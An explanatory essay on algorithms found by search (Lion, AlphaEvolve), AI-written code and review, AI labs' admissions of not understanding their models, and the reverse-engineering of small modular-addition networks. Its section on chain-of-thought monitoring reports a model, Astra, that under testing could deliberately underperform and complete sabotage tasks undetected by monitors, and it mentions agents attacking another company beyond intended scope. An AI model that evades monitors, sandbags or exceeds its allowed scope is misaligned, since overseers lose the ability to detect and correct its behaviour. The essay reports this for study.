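The update rule shows part of their answer. If λ = 1 and a weight has grown to 1.5, the decay term pulls it down by 1.5 step sizes and the sign term can push it up by at most one, so the weight shrinks whatever the data are. The same happens to any weight above 1 or below −1. For other values of λ, the limits are 1/λ and −1/λ. Lion therefore keeps every weight within a fixed range, although nobody asked for this and no line of the program sets such a limit.

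It was harder to prove that Lion still reduces the error once the weights are inside that range. The error can go up for a while, because momentum may carry the weights past a good value. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a different quantity that never goes up, called a Lyapunov function. They found one that combines the error with the momentum, and they admit that they got it by working backwards from the inequalities they needed "with some guesswork". This function shows that Lion searches for a low point of the error with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. When they trained a small image network with λ = 10, all its weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps, as the theory predicts.

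With this explanation, an engineer can rule out some values of λ before training anything. If the best solution to a task needs a weight of 1.5, for example, Lion can't reach it with any λ above 2/3. But the explanation doesn't account for Lion's advantage on images, because other optimisers could minimise the same error within the same limits and end up with different networks.

Optimisers that people design can have the same problem. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* uses theory developed for Lion to work out what Muon, one such optimiser, minimises. But designers usually have some reason for each part of an optimiser, whereas the reasons for Lion's parts had to be worked out later. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that produced sign-based updates, which may mean that such updates are generally useful. However, that search built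 its candidates from components of existing optimisers, so its result was not fully independent of earlier designs.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Lion's search made its changes at random. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model propose them, and this makes a large difference to how the resulting code reads. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

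1. A person supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, marks the blocks that may change, and writes a function that scores any version.
2. The software picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
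4. The software applies the edits, runs the new program, scores it and files it in the database.

AlphaEvolve uses promising programs as starting points for later prompts. It needs thousands of replies from the model and can evolve hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system from the same laboratory, needed millions of replies and could evolve 10 to 20 lines.

In an overview diagram, Novikov and colleagues assign the question "What?" to the human and "How?" to AlphaEvolve. This fairly describes any evolutionary search, though answering "What?" also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

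Two things make readable results more likely. A language model has learned from code that people wrote, so its edits tend to use sensible names and familiar structures, which random mutation would almost never produce. The user can also have a language model grade each program for simplicity and add that grade to the score, whereas Thompson's fitness function gave no credit for being understandable. The model's grade may not match an engineer's, however.

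Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a scheduling rule the system found for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google also lists the advantages of human-readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". An engineer who finds jobs piling up on the wrong machines can read the rule and see which term sent them there, whereas with a neural network she would have only a list of weights to examine.

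In Google DeepMind's 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, the laboratory's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praises a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. The surprise was apparently part of the design's appeal. However, the remark comes from a promotional post, and engineers may have understood the design perfectly well once they had seen it.

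Other groups have built open versions of the same idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, a March 2026 system that its makers describe as "meta-evolution".

### When the discovered rule is a network

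A search for a better algorithm can produce a neural network instead of code. One example is DiscoRL, a rule for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that Oh and colleagues published in 2025. To find out why DiscoRL made a particular change, someone has to analyze the network's internals, whereas for Lion they only have to read six lines of arithmetic.

The Google team that developed Lion wrote that learned optimisers of this general kind, which are neural networks usually trained on a limited number of small tasks, struggle with much larger models. Many programs from the team's own search also failed on larger tasks, but the team could pick out the better candidates and simplify them.

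Searching for readable programs can take a lot of computation, however. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes Lion as interpretable but the search that produced it as inefficient, because a single run had to evaluate about 30,000 programs. Each evaluation takes fairly little computation for image recognition, but in reinforcement learning it usually requires simulating a whole environment, and programs with different structures are hard to run in parallel on one graphics chip. The paper's experiments did not include this kind of search. When evaluation requires a lot of computation, researchers therefore have an incentive to choose the form of rule that they will find harder to explain.

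### Checking a result without understanding it

For some discovered algorithms, a lack of explanation hardly matters, because anyone can check the result completely. One example is AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery, a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 grids of numbers (matrices). The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 by 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 by 4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

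Strassen's method shows how the check works. The top right entry of a 2 by 2 product should be *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Strassen computes it as

*a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) + (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂

Multiplying out the brackets gives *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel. This proves the formula for all numbers, and the person doing the algebra doesn't need to know how Strassen thought of it. In the 4 by 4 case, the answer has 16 entries, and each could contain any of the 256 products of one number from each matrix. A computer therefore compares 4,096 coefficients with the right ones, and if they all match, the method is correct.

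AlphaEvolve evolved a search procedure, which then found the multiplication method. The announcement describes 15 mutations to the procedure's components, including how it sets its starting values and the error it minimises. Someone might study those changes for weeks without seeing why the combination succeeded, but that would not affect the 4,096 coefficients.

The kissing problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, which beat the previous record. To verify it, one checks that every sphere touches the central one and that the two spheres in each of the 175,528 pairs are far enough apart not to overlap. This check shows that 593 spheres fit, but not whether 594 would. An explanation of why the arrangement is good might help answer that question.

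Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search for a faster sorting routine into a single-player game and trained a system to play it. Three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so 13 tests are enough to check a routine that sorts them purely by comparing them. For longer lists, the number of possible orderings soon becomes too large to test them all.

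In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed that Google's chip designers remove some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. According to the announcement, such a proposal must pass verification that the circuit still works correctly. The engineers can compare the new circuit's answers with the original's, and if they match, accept the new circuit without knowing how AlphaEvolve arrived at it.

Nobody can write down the correct assignment of next month's jobs to machines, so Google can only measure how the Borg rule performs on the jobs that arrive. The 0.7 per cent figure is an average over past work, and it might change if the mix of jobs does. Similarly, the Texas proof covers what Lion minimises, but the evidence that Lion trains better networks comes from the tasks people have tried. Readable code is most useful in such cases, because an engineer who can read the rule has some chance of predicting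 which jobs it will handle badly.

A checked result can also lead to an explanation. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Google's 2026 update that tools like AlphaEvolve let mathematicians quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find rigorous proofs. Whether anyone looks for an explanation depends on the field. Mathematicians have a reason to look because they get credit for proofs, but a company with a faster chip may have no reason to ask why it is faster.

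The evaluator has to test the right thing. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to software for computing on encrypted data. Only top-ranked programs that pass the correctness check go back into the database, but a wrong program can still pass if the check doesn't detect the error, as GenProg's empty list passed its tests.

### The Bun port

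Most code that AI systems produce comes from a language model responding to a programmer's request for a feature or a repair, not from an evolutionary search. The programmer rarely has a formula to compare the code with, and there is often far more code than anyone wants to read.

One large example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner started writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved it to another language, Rust, and how an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he has an interest in the success he reports.

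Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, quotes Sumner as saying that he wanted the rewrite because he was tired of worrying about crashes. Sumner had been promising an account of the rewrite since 9 May, and it appeared on 8 July. Willison notes that this wait was longer than the rewrite itself, which therefore took less than two months. He describes the process as extremely sophisticated, with trial runs and "adversarial review", in which reviewers set out to find faults in the work.

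Anthropic soon began using the result. On 19 July, Willison searched the text inside the Claude program on his own computer and found a Bun version number newer than the latest regular release, along with the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

This code is not opaque in the way Thompson's chip was. Sumner designed the original program and presumably knows what its parts are for. Because the new version is a port, one can also check it unusually well by giving both versions the same input and comparing what they do. And the Rust compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before a program can run, except in passages that the programmer marks as unsafe. All of this is evidence about how the code behaves, and none of it requires anyone to have read the 563 files. Anyone who needs to change one of those files will have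 to read it first.

### Who reads the code

Software teams use pull requests to make sure that at least two people have looked at a change. A developer proposes the change to the shared code, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. Several studies suggest that this routine is under strain.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool in open-source projects closed without explicit review, and that 67.5 per cent of them came from people who did not own the code they were changing. These changes got less scrutiny than those from core members, contrary to what one would expect, and went through faster. Maintainers may have rejected some of the closed requests, so the finding does not show how much unread code entered these projects.

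*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place, and people often steered an agent instead of reading the code independently. The paper also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This might be because AI-generated code is harder to understand, because reviewers trust it less, or because people give AI tools different kinds of tasks, and the figure alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

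*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had introduced a "2x" mandate, tested whether lenient reviewers were letting more faulty code through. If they were, programmers should have to repair their own code more often. For each pull request accepted after the mandate, the researchers therefore checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. They compared AI-labelled requests with others by the same author in the same month and adjusted for the size of the change.

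Fixes followed within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after pull requests labelled as AI-written, against a base rate of 45.5 per cent. As a control, the study also counted later pull requests for new features, which faulty code should not affect. These followed AI-labelled requests 4.8 points more often, because developers were busier after submitting AI-written code. In a direct comparison of the two effects, the excess of fixes was only 0.3 points at 7 days and 0.6 at 14, both well within what chance would produce.

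The researchers call the result suggestive because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. Their method would also miss a bug that a colleague repaired or one discovered after three weeks. Because it measures only faults, it would not detect working code that nobody on the team understands. The study gives some reason to doubt that AI-written code was causing a large number of quick repairs at this company, but it does not show that skipping review is safe.

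It is harder to establish whether programmers come to understand less when a model writes the code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they could not. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the paper does not attribute the gap to AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning access to the AI tool, and the paper lists a 2026 randomised trial of 64 professionals by Shen and Tamkin.

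### Unread code and unexplained code

On this evidence, the gap in understanding ordinary software comes mostly from lack of time. A competent reader can usually work out what code written by a language model does. At 300 lines an hour, she would need about 330 hours, or two months of full-time reading, to get through a hundred thousand lines. That is expensive, but a company can decide to pay for it. She could read Lion's six lines in a minute, but she will not learn from rereading them why Lion trains better image networks than AdamW.

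Staff who lack the time to read a model's code may never catch up. If the model writes code faster than they can read it, the unread part grows every month, and they know less and less of the program they are responsible for. They can ask a model to explain a passage, but only while they have access to one. Gergely Orosz mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner, US export controls had made Fable, the model behind the port, unavailable. Developers who had read the new code could have kept maintaining it without the model.

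## What AI laboratories say about their own models

The language models that write this code were themselves produced by a search, and the companies that train them say openly that they cannot explain how the models work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", which he says tends to shock people who don't work on AI. Not understanding the mechanism inside a model is different from not knowing when the model will fail or what AI will do to the world, but journalists tend to quote admissions of all three side by side as if they were the same.

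### Statements about mechanism

Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it picks certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Anthropic does know how it produced the model, since it chose the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm. Amodei compares these choices to the water, sunlight and trellis that a gardener provides for a plant. He adds that because Anthropic doesn't know the mechanism, it also knows less about how the model can fail. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse, and the only way to learn that a particular one exists is to find it.

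In a November 2025 post on sparse circuits, OpenAI wrote that training produces "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". OpenAI had trained the small models described in the post to be easier to interpret, but it acknowledged that large parts of even these models remained uninterpreted.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover a trained network's mechanism from its weights and internal activity. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The researchers wrote that goals of that kind "still feel far out of reach", though they could not rule out that more time and investment would achieve them. They credited the field's practical successes to a "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" of models.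 The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on tasks with a clear result, whether or not the work explains the network.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a 2025 podcast interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" (quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). He said he didn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give robust guarantees, and that he wanted to combine several methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

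An essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), has a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". According to a Ukrainian news report on the essay, РБК-Україна's *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, he says developers grow an AI system through billions of optimisation steps, which leaves its internal logic too complex to understand fully. Amodei, at a competing laboratory, similarly compares developing AI to growing a plant.

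### Statements about failure and consequences

Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the same month, reports that the people building AI "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". Among its evidence is a sentence by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." This may well be true, but it is about the consequences of AI, so it is not evidence that the builders don't understand how their models work. The engineers who built the first cars knew what every part did but could not have predicted the growth of suburbs. Similarly, Altman could have a complete account of a model's mechanism and still not know how the model will affect employment.

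Axios also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". These audits check whether a model has goals or habits that its developer does not want. Hubinger added that auditors would need new techniques, for example ones based on interpretability, to keep up. His worry is that existing methods of finding failures are becoming less effective, not that current models are bad. In November 2025, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and explained why he was still very worried about later ones.

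Pachocki writes, in a passage of his essay quoted in The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, that as models get smarter, they encounter situations less and less like their training. Models may not apply the values they learned to these new situations, so their developers may struggle "to be sure how they will act". He also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

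### The 2027 target

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he wants a check-up for models, like an MRI scan, that would probably reveal tendencies to deceive, weaknesses to jailbreaks and much else.

Amodei also gives a slower timetable in the same essay. He says he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two statements are compatible, since a method could catch most problems some years before it is comparable to an MRI. Still, the bet is closer to a forecast than the target, which is a company's ambition. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the target date may reflect when he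 thought Anthropic would need the method more than when he expected to have it.

Hubinger's remark is some evidence of how things stood in September 2026, although he was not discussing the target. If interpretability already detected most problems reliably, the head of stress-testing at Anthropic would be unlikely to list it among the new techniques that auditors would need. Little time was left to meet the target, whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

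### Astra's chain of thought

Reasoning models give developers an easier source of information than the weights. Before it answers or acts, a reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, and a second program can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The mechanism produces the text but is not fully recorded in it, because a model can compute things that it never writes down. But if the text reliably mentions what the model is doing, a monitor can catch misbehaviour without anyone understanding the weights.

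OpenAI's researchers had warned that this might not last. Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a mid-2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI called relying on it fully "a brittle strategy".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's "monitorability", or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the details from the system card, the developer's published test results. Astra's chains of thought were often shorter, left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and were more often empty or nearly empty. According to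 Forkast, a separate measure of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

OpenAI attached several caveats. The findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that take little reasoning. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. For example, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious misbehaviour.

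That last figure is hard to compare with the others. If the flags depended on what the models wrote in their chains of thought, a model that wrote fewer incriminating things there would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better.

People also disagree about why monitorability fell. OpenAI had changed the model's architecture. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the change lets a model compute for longer before it produces each piece of text, which may make its reasoning less transparent. Forkast blames the architecture. OpenAI said it was confident that the architecture was not the cause, and that the fall coincided with Astra's ability to do tasks without first putting them into words. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was still investigating why. OpenAI knew how it had built both models, but that was not enough to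 settle why one was harder to monitor than the other.

Outsiders can seldom check a laboratory's claims about what it does not understand, but the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, and the system card includes its review. According to a summary by the UK's AI minister, reported by The Stack, the institute found that Astra could solve significantly harder problems than before without showing its reasoning, and that its raw reasoning was "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". The minister thought it too early to say whether later models would show the same changes. The institute also found that up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. This separate problem concerns what OpenAI's service passes on to users, not what the model writes.

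### Who gains from the admissions

Some of the laboratories' statements could harm their own interests, and these deserve extra weight because people rarely say things that damage them unless they believe them. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, and that it is a legal barrier in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain decisions. Saying so could deter potential customers. OpenAI made a more awkward admission in its report on Astra, which said that the company's new flagship was worse than the old one in a respect that its safety strategy depends on.

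Other admissions help to raise money. Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, said that "nobody understands the mechanisms by which AI models fail" in Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), a funding notice from the same month as Amodei's essay. Anthropic was one of the investors, and the notice quotes Amodei explaining why. When Goodfire announced its next round in *Our Series B*, it again said it was founded because "every frontier model is a black box".

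Amodei's essay also serves Anthropic's interests. He advertises jobs on its interpretability team and says the company will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He argues for controls on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would give interpretability research time to catch up. He also advises governments not to mandate interpretability tests yet, because the practice is too undeveloped for anyone to know what a law should require. These interests do not make his admission false.

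Two further motives are harder to document. A title like *An Alien Mind* makes a product sound formidable, whatever its author intended. A company whose model has done damage may also prefer to blame the mystery of neural networks rather than its own badly isolated test environment. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reports, investigators found written reasoning in which an agent called the attack "outside intended scope". Much of the investigators' difficulty was the volume of such text rather than an unexplained mechanism, and they delegated much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents because there was so much to read.

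The public record may also leave things out. Korbak had written that he was "deeply worried" by the fall in monitorability and that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now". Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. Understanding AI points out that, either way, the remaining staff have to wonder about the real reasons. If they now say less about what they don't understand, that would not show that they understand more.

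AI companies' spending decisions may be better evidence than their executives' writing. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the company and examine models during training. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to the report, OpenAI was investigating safety incidents at the time and wanted Goodfire's technology to better understand its models' behaviour, though it may have had other reasons as well.

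OpenAI presented its arrangement with Goodfire as one of four independent assessments, but critics doubt that it is independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has said what Goodfire's "deep access" includes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work. These are good reasons not to treat Goodfire as an outside check on OpenAI's safety. But they also make the arrangement stronger evidence that OpenAI does not understand its models, because it has little reason to pretend ignorance to its own researchers.

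### Whether the admissions are overstated

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers and staff, and senior people at all three say that nobody has a full account of how their models work. DeepMind's researchers would have gained the most from claiming to have one, but they said it was out of reach. It is therefore very unlikely that any of these companies had such an account and was keeping it secret. These statements don't show that the companies understand nothing about their models.

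Amodei gives examples of what Anthropic can explain. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can follow the processing from "Dallas" to an internal representation of Texas and then to "Austin". They have also seen a model plan ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry. When Amodei says "we do not understand" these systems, he means that such explanations cover a small part of what a model does.

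Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the pessimism went much too far. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his claim that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights are public, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main function. Some OpenAI employees considered this a historic moment. Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's sparse models, were less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz considers the work important but does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved, and he warns that the 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this claim, as it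 did when its chief executive said that nobody understood how models fail.

Even if the 90 per cent figure is correct, a list of what each neuron responds to would leave out how the neurons together produce an answer. Thompson and Layzell knew the logical function of every gate in their tone circuit but could not say how it measured the length of a pulse.

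## Small neural networks reverse-engineered in full

Researchers have explained how the parts of a few small networks work together to produce an answer. The best-known of these networks does addition modulo 113, in which numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the network's method from its weights, and they describe the method and how they tested it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

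### Addition by rotation

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it has only one layer. A transformer takes a row of symbols as input. Attention heads copy information from one position in the row to another, and hidden units like those in the exclusive-or network then process it. This network's input was two numbers and an equals sign, and it had to choose among 113 answers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

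The trained network turns addition into rotation:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
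3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns the result back by the angle of *c* and takes the cosine, which gives a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).
4. It adds up the scores from a few frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

The method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. Take 3 + 6, which is 9, or 2 after wrapping round. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The scores are as follows:

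| Answer *c* | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then a whole number of turns. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62 at frequency 1. At frequency 2 they are twice as far away and score −0.22, so adding the two columns widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

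With 113 numbers, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the nearest wrong answer, which would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above about 2.6.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the activity of every part of the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. This suggested a method based on waves but did not prove it, so they checked whether the formula predicted the network's scores. The network gives 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million scores in total. The formula, with one adjustable strength for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in them.

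They then used ablation, switching off part of a system or holding it constant to see what changes, as Thompson did when he clamped the cells of his chip. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. They also found the ten patterns of hidden-unit activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that the output layer uses to compute its answer. Keeping only these patterns halved the error, while removing only these made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal odds.

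The reductions in error have no practical value, since the error was already less than a millionth. But if the account had missed something the network needed, discarding everything outside the account should have made the network worse. The paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm is therefore fair for what determines the answer, but slightly overstated for the individual parts, because 79 of the 512 hidden units did not closely fit a description in terms of a single frequency.

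Knowing the mechanism also showed that the network began learning the general method long before its test scores improved. It soon got all its training sums right but failed on most others until roughly its 10,000th pass through the data, when it improved abruptly. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues measured the training error without the five frequencies throughout training. From about the 1,400th pass onwards, leaving them out raised the error more and more, so the network was already coming to rely on rotation. The method was in place by about the 9,400th pass. The scores jumped afterwards, as weight decay, the same pull towards zero that Lion applies, removed the memorised answers. The researchers had to dissect the finished network before they knew which frequencies to follow, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

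*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in a network that does such sums with pictures of numbers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses this account to restrict a network's structure so that it should learn to use rotation without memorising first.

### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks can also learn a different method of modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the rotation method, which they call the Clock, but a second, almost identical network learned another method, which they call the Pizza.

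The two networks differed in their attention heads. In the second, the researchers fixed the attention so that it always gave every position the same weight, which meant that the network could only add its two inputs together before the hidden units processed them. The Clock method has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and adjustable attention is what makes this possible. The Pizza method needs no such multiplication:

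1. Place both numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Find the point halfway between them, which lies somewhere inside the circle.
3. Work out which line through the centre this midpoint is on. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the line gives the answer.

Finding the line requires only absolute values, and a pair of ReLU units can compute these, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

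The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet and are hard to tell apart. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, where *k* is the frequency and *p* is the number at which the sums wrap round. With *p* = 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 come to 2. At frequency 1, this factor is 1 for the first sum but only 0.22 for the second. At frequency 2, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so a second circle can make up for the weakness of the first.

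To find out which method the second network used, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With one circle left, the network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right. With three left, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the standard transformer got every sum right.

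When intact, the two networks gave the same answer to every possible question, so checking their answers alone could not have told them apart. An engineer who assumed that the second network used the Clock would have expected it to handle all pairs equally well, and so would have been wrong about which sums fail first when the network is damaged. The 75 per cent figure also shows that an explanation can account for most of a network's output and still describe the wrong method.

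Many of the other networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers, varying how much of the attention was adjustable and, in some runs, the width of the network. Of those that got every test sum right, only 34.31 per cent arranged their numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or in a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later. The cut-off for counting a network as circular was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have been nearly circular, but most of the networks that had mastered this small task still used methods that nobody had yet explained.

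### Whether there is one right explanation

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, certain remainders are enough to identify a number within a limited range. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one of the Pizza networks, a group of hidden units with frequency 15 favours answers spaced about 4 apart, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Other groups favour answers with different spacings, and the right answer is the one they all favour.

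Even if this is true, the Clock and the Pizza could still differ in ways that matter. An account that covers both has to leave out the Pizza's weakness on opposite pairs, which someone would need to know about to predict its errors. Anyone who claims to understand a network should therefore say at what level they understand it and what their explanation lets them predict.

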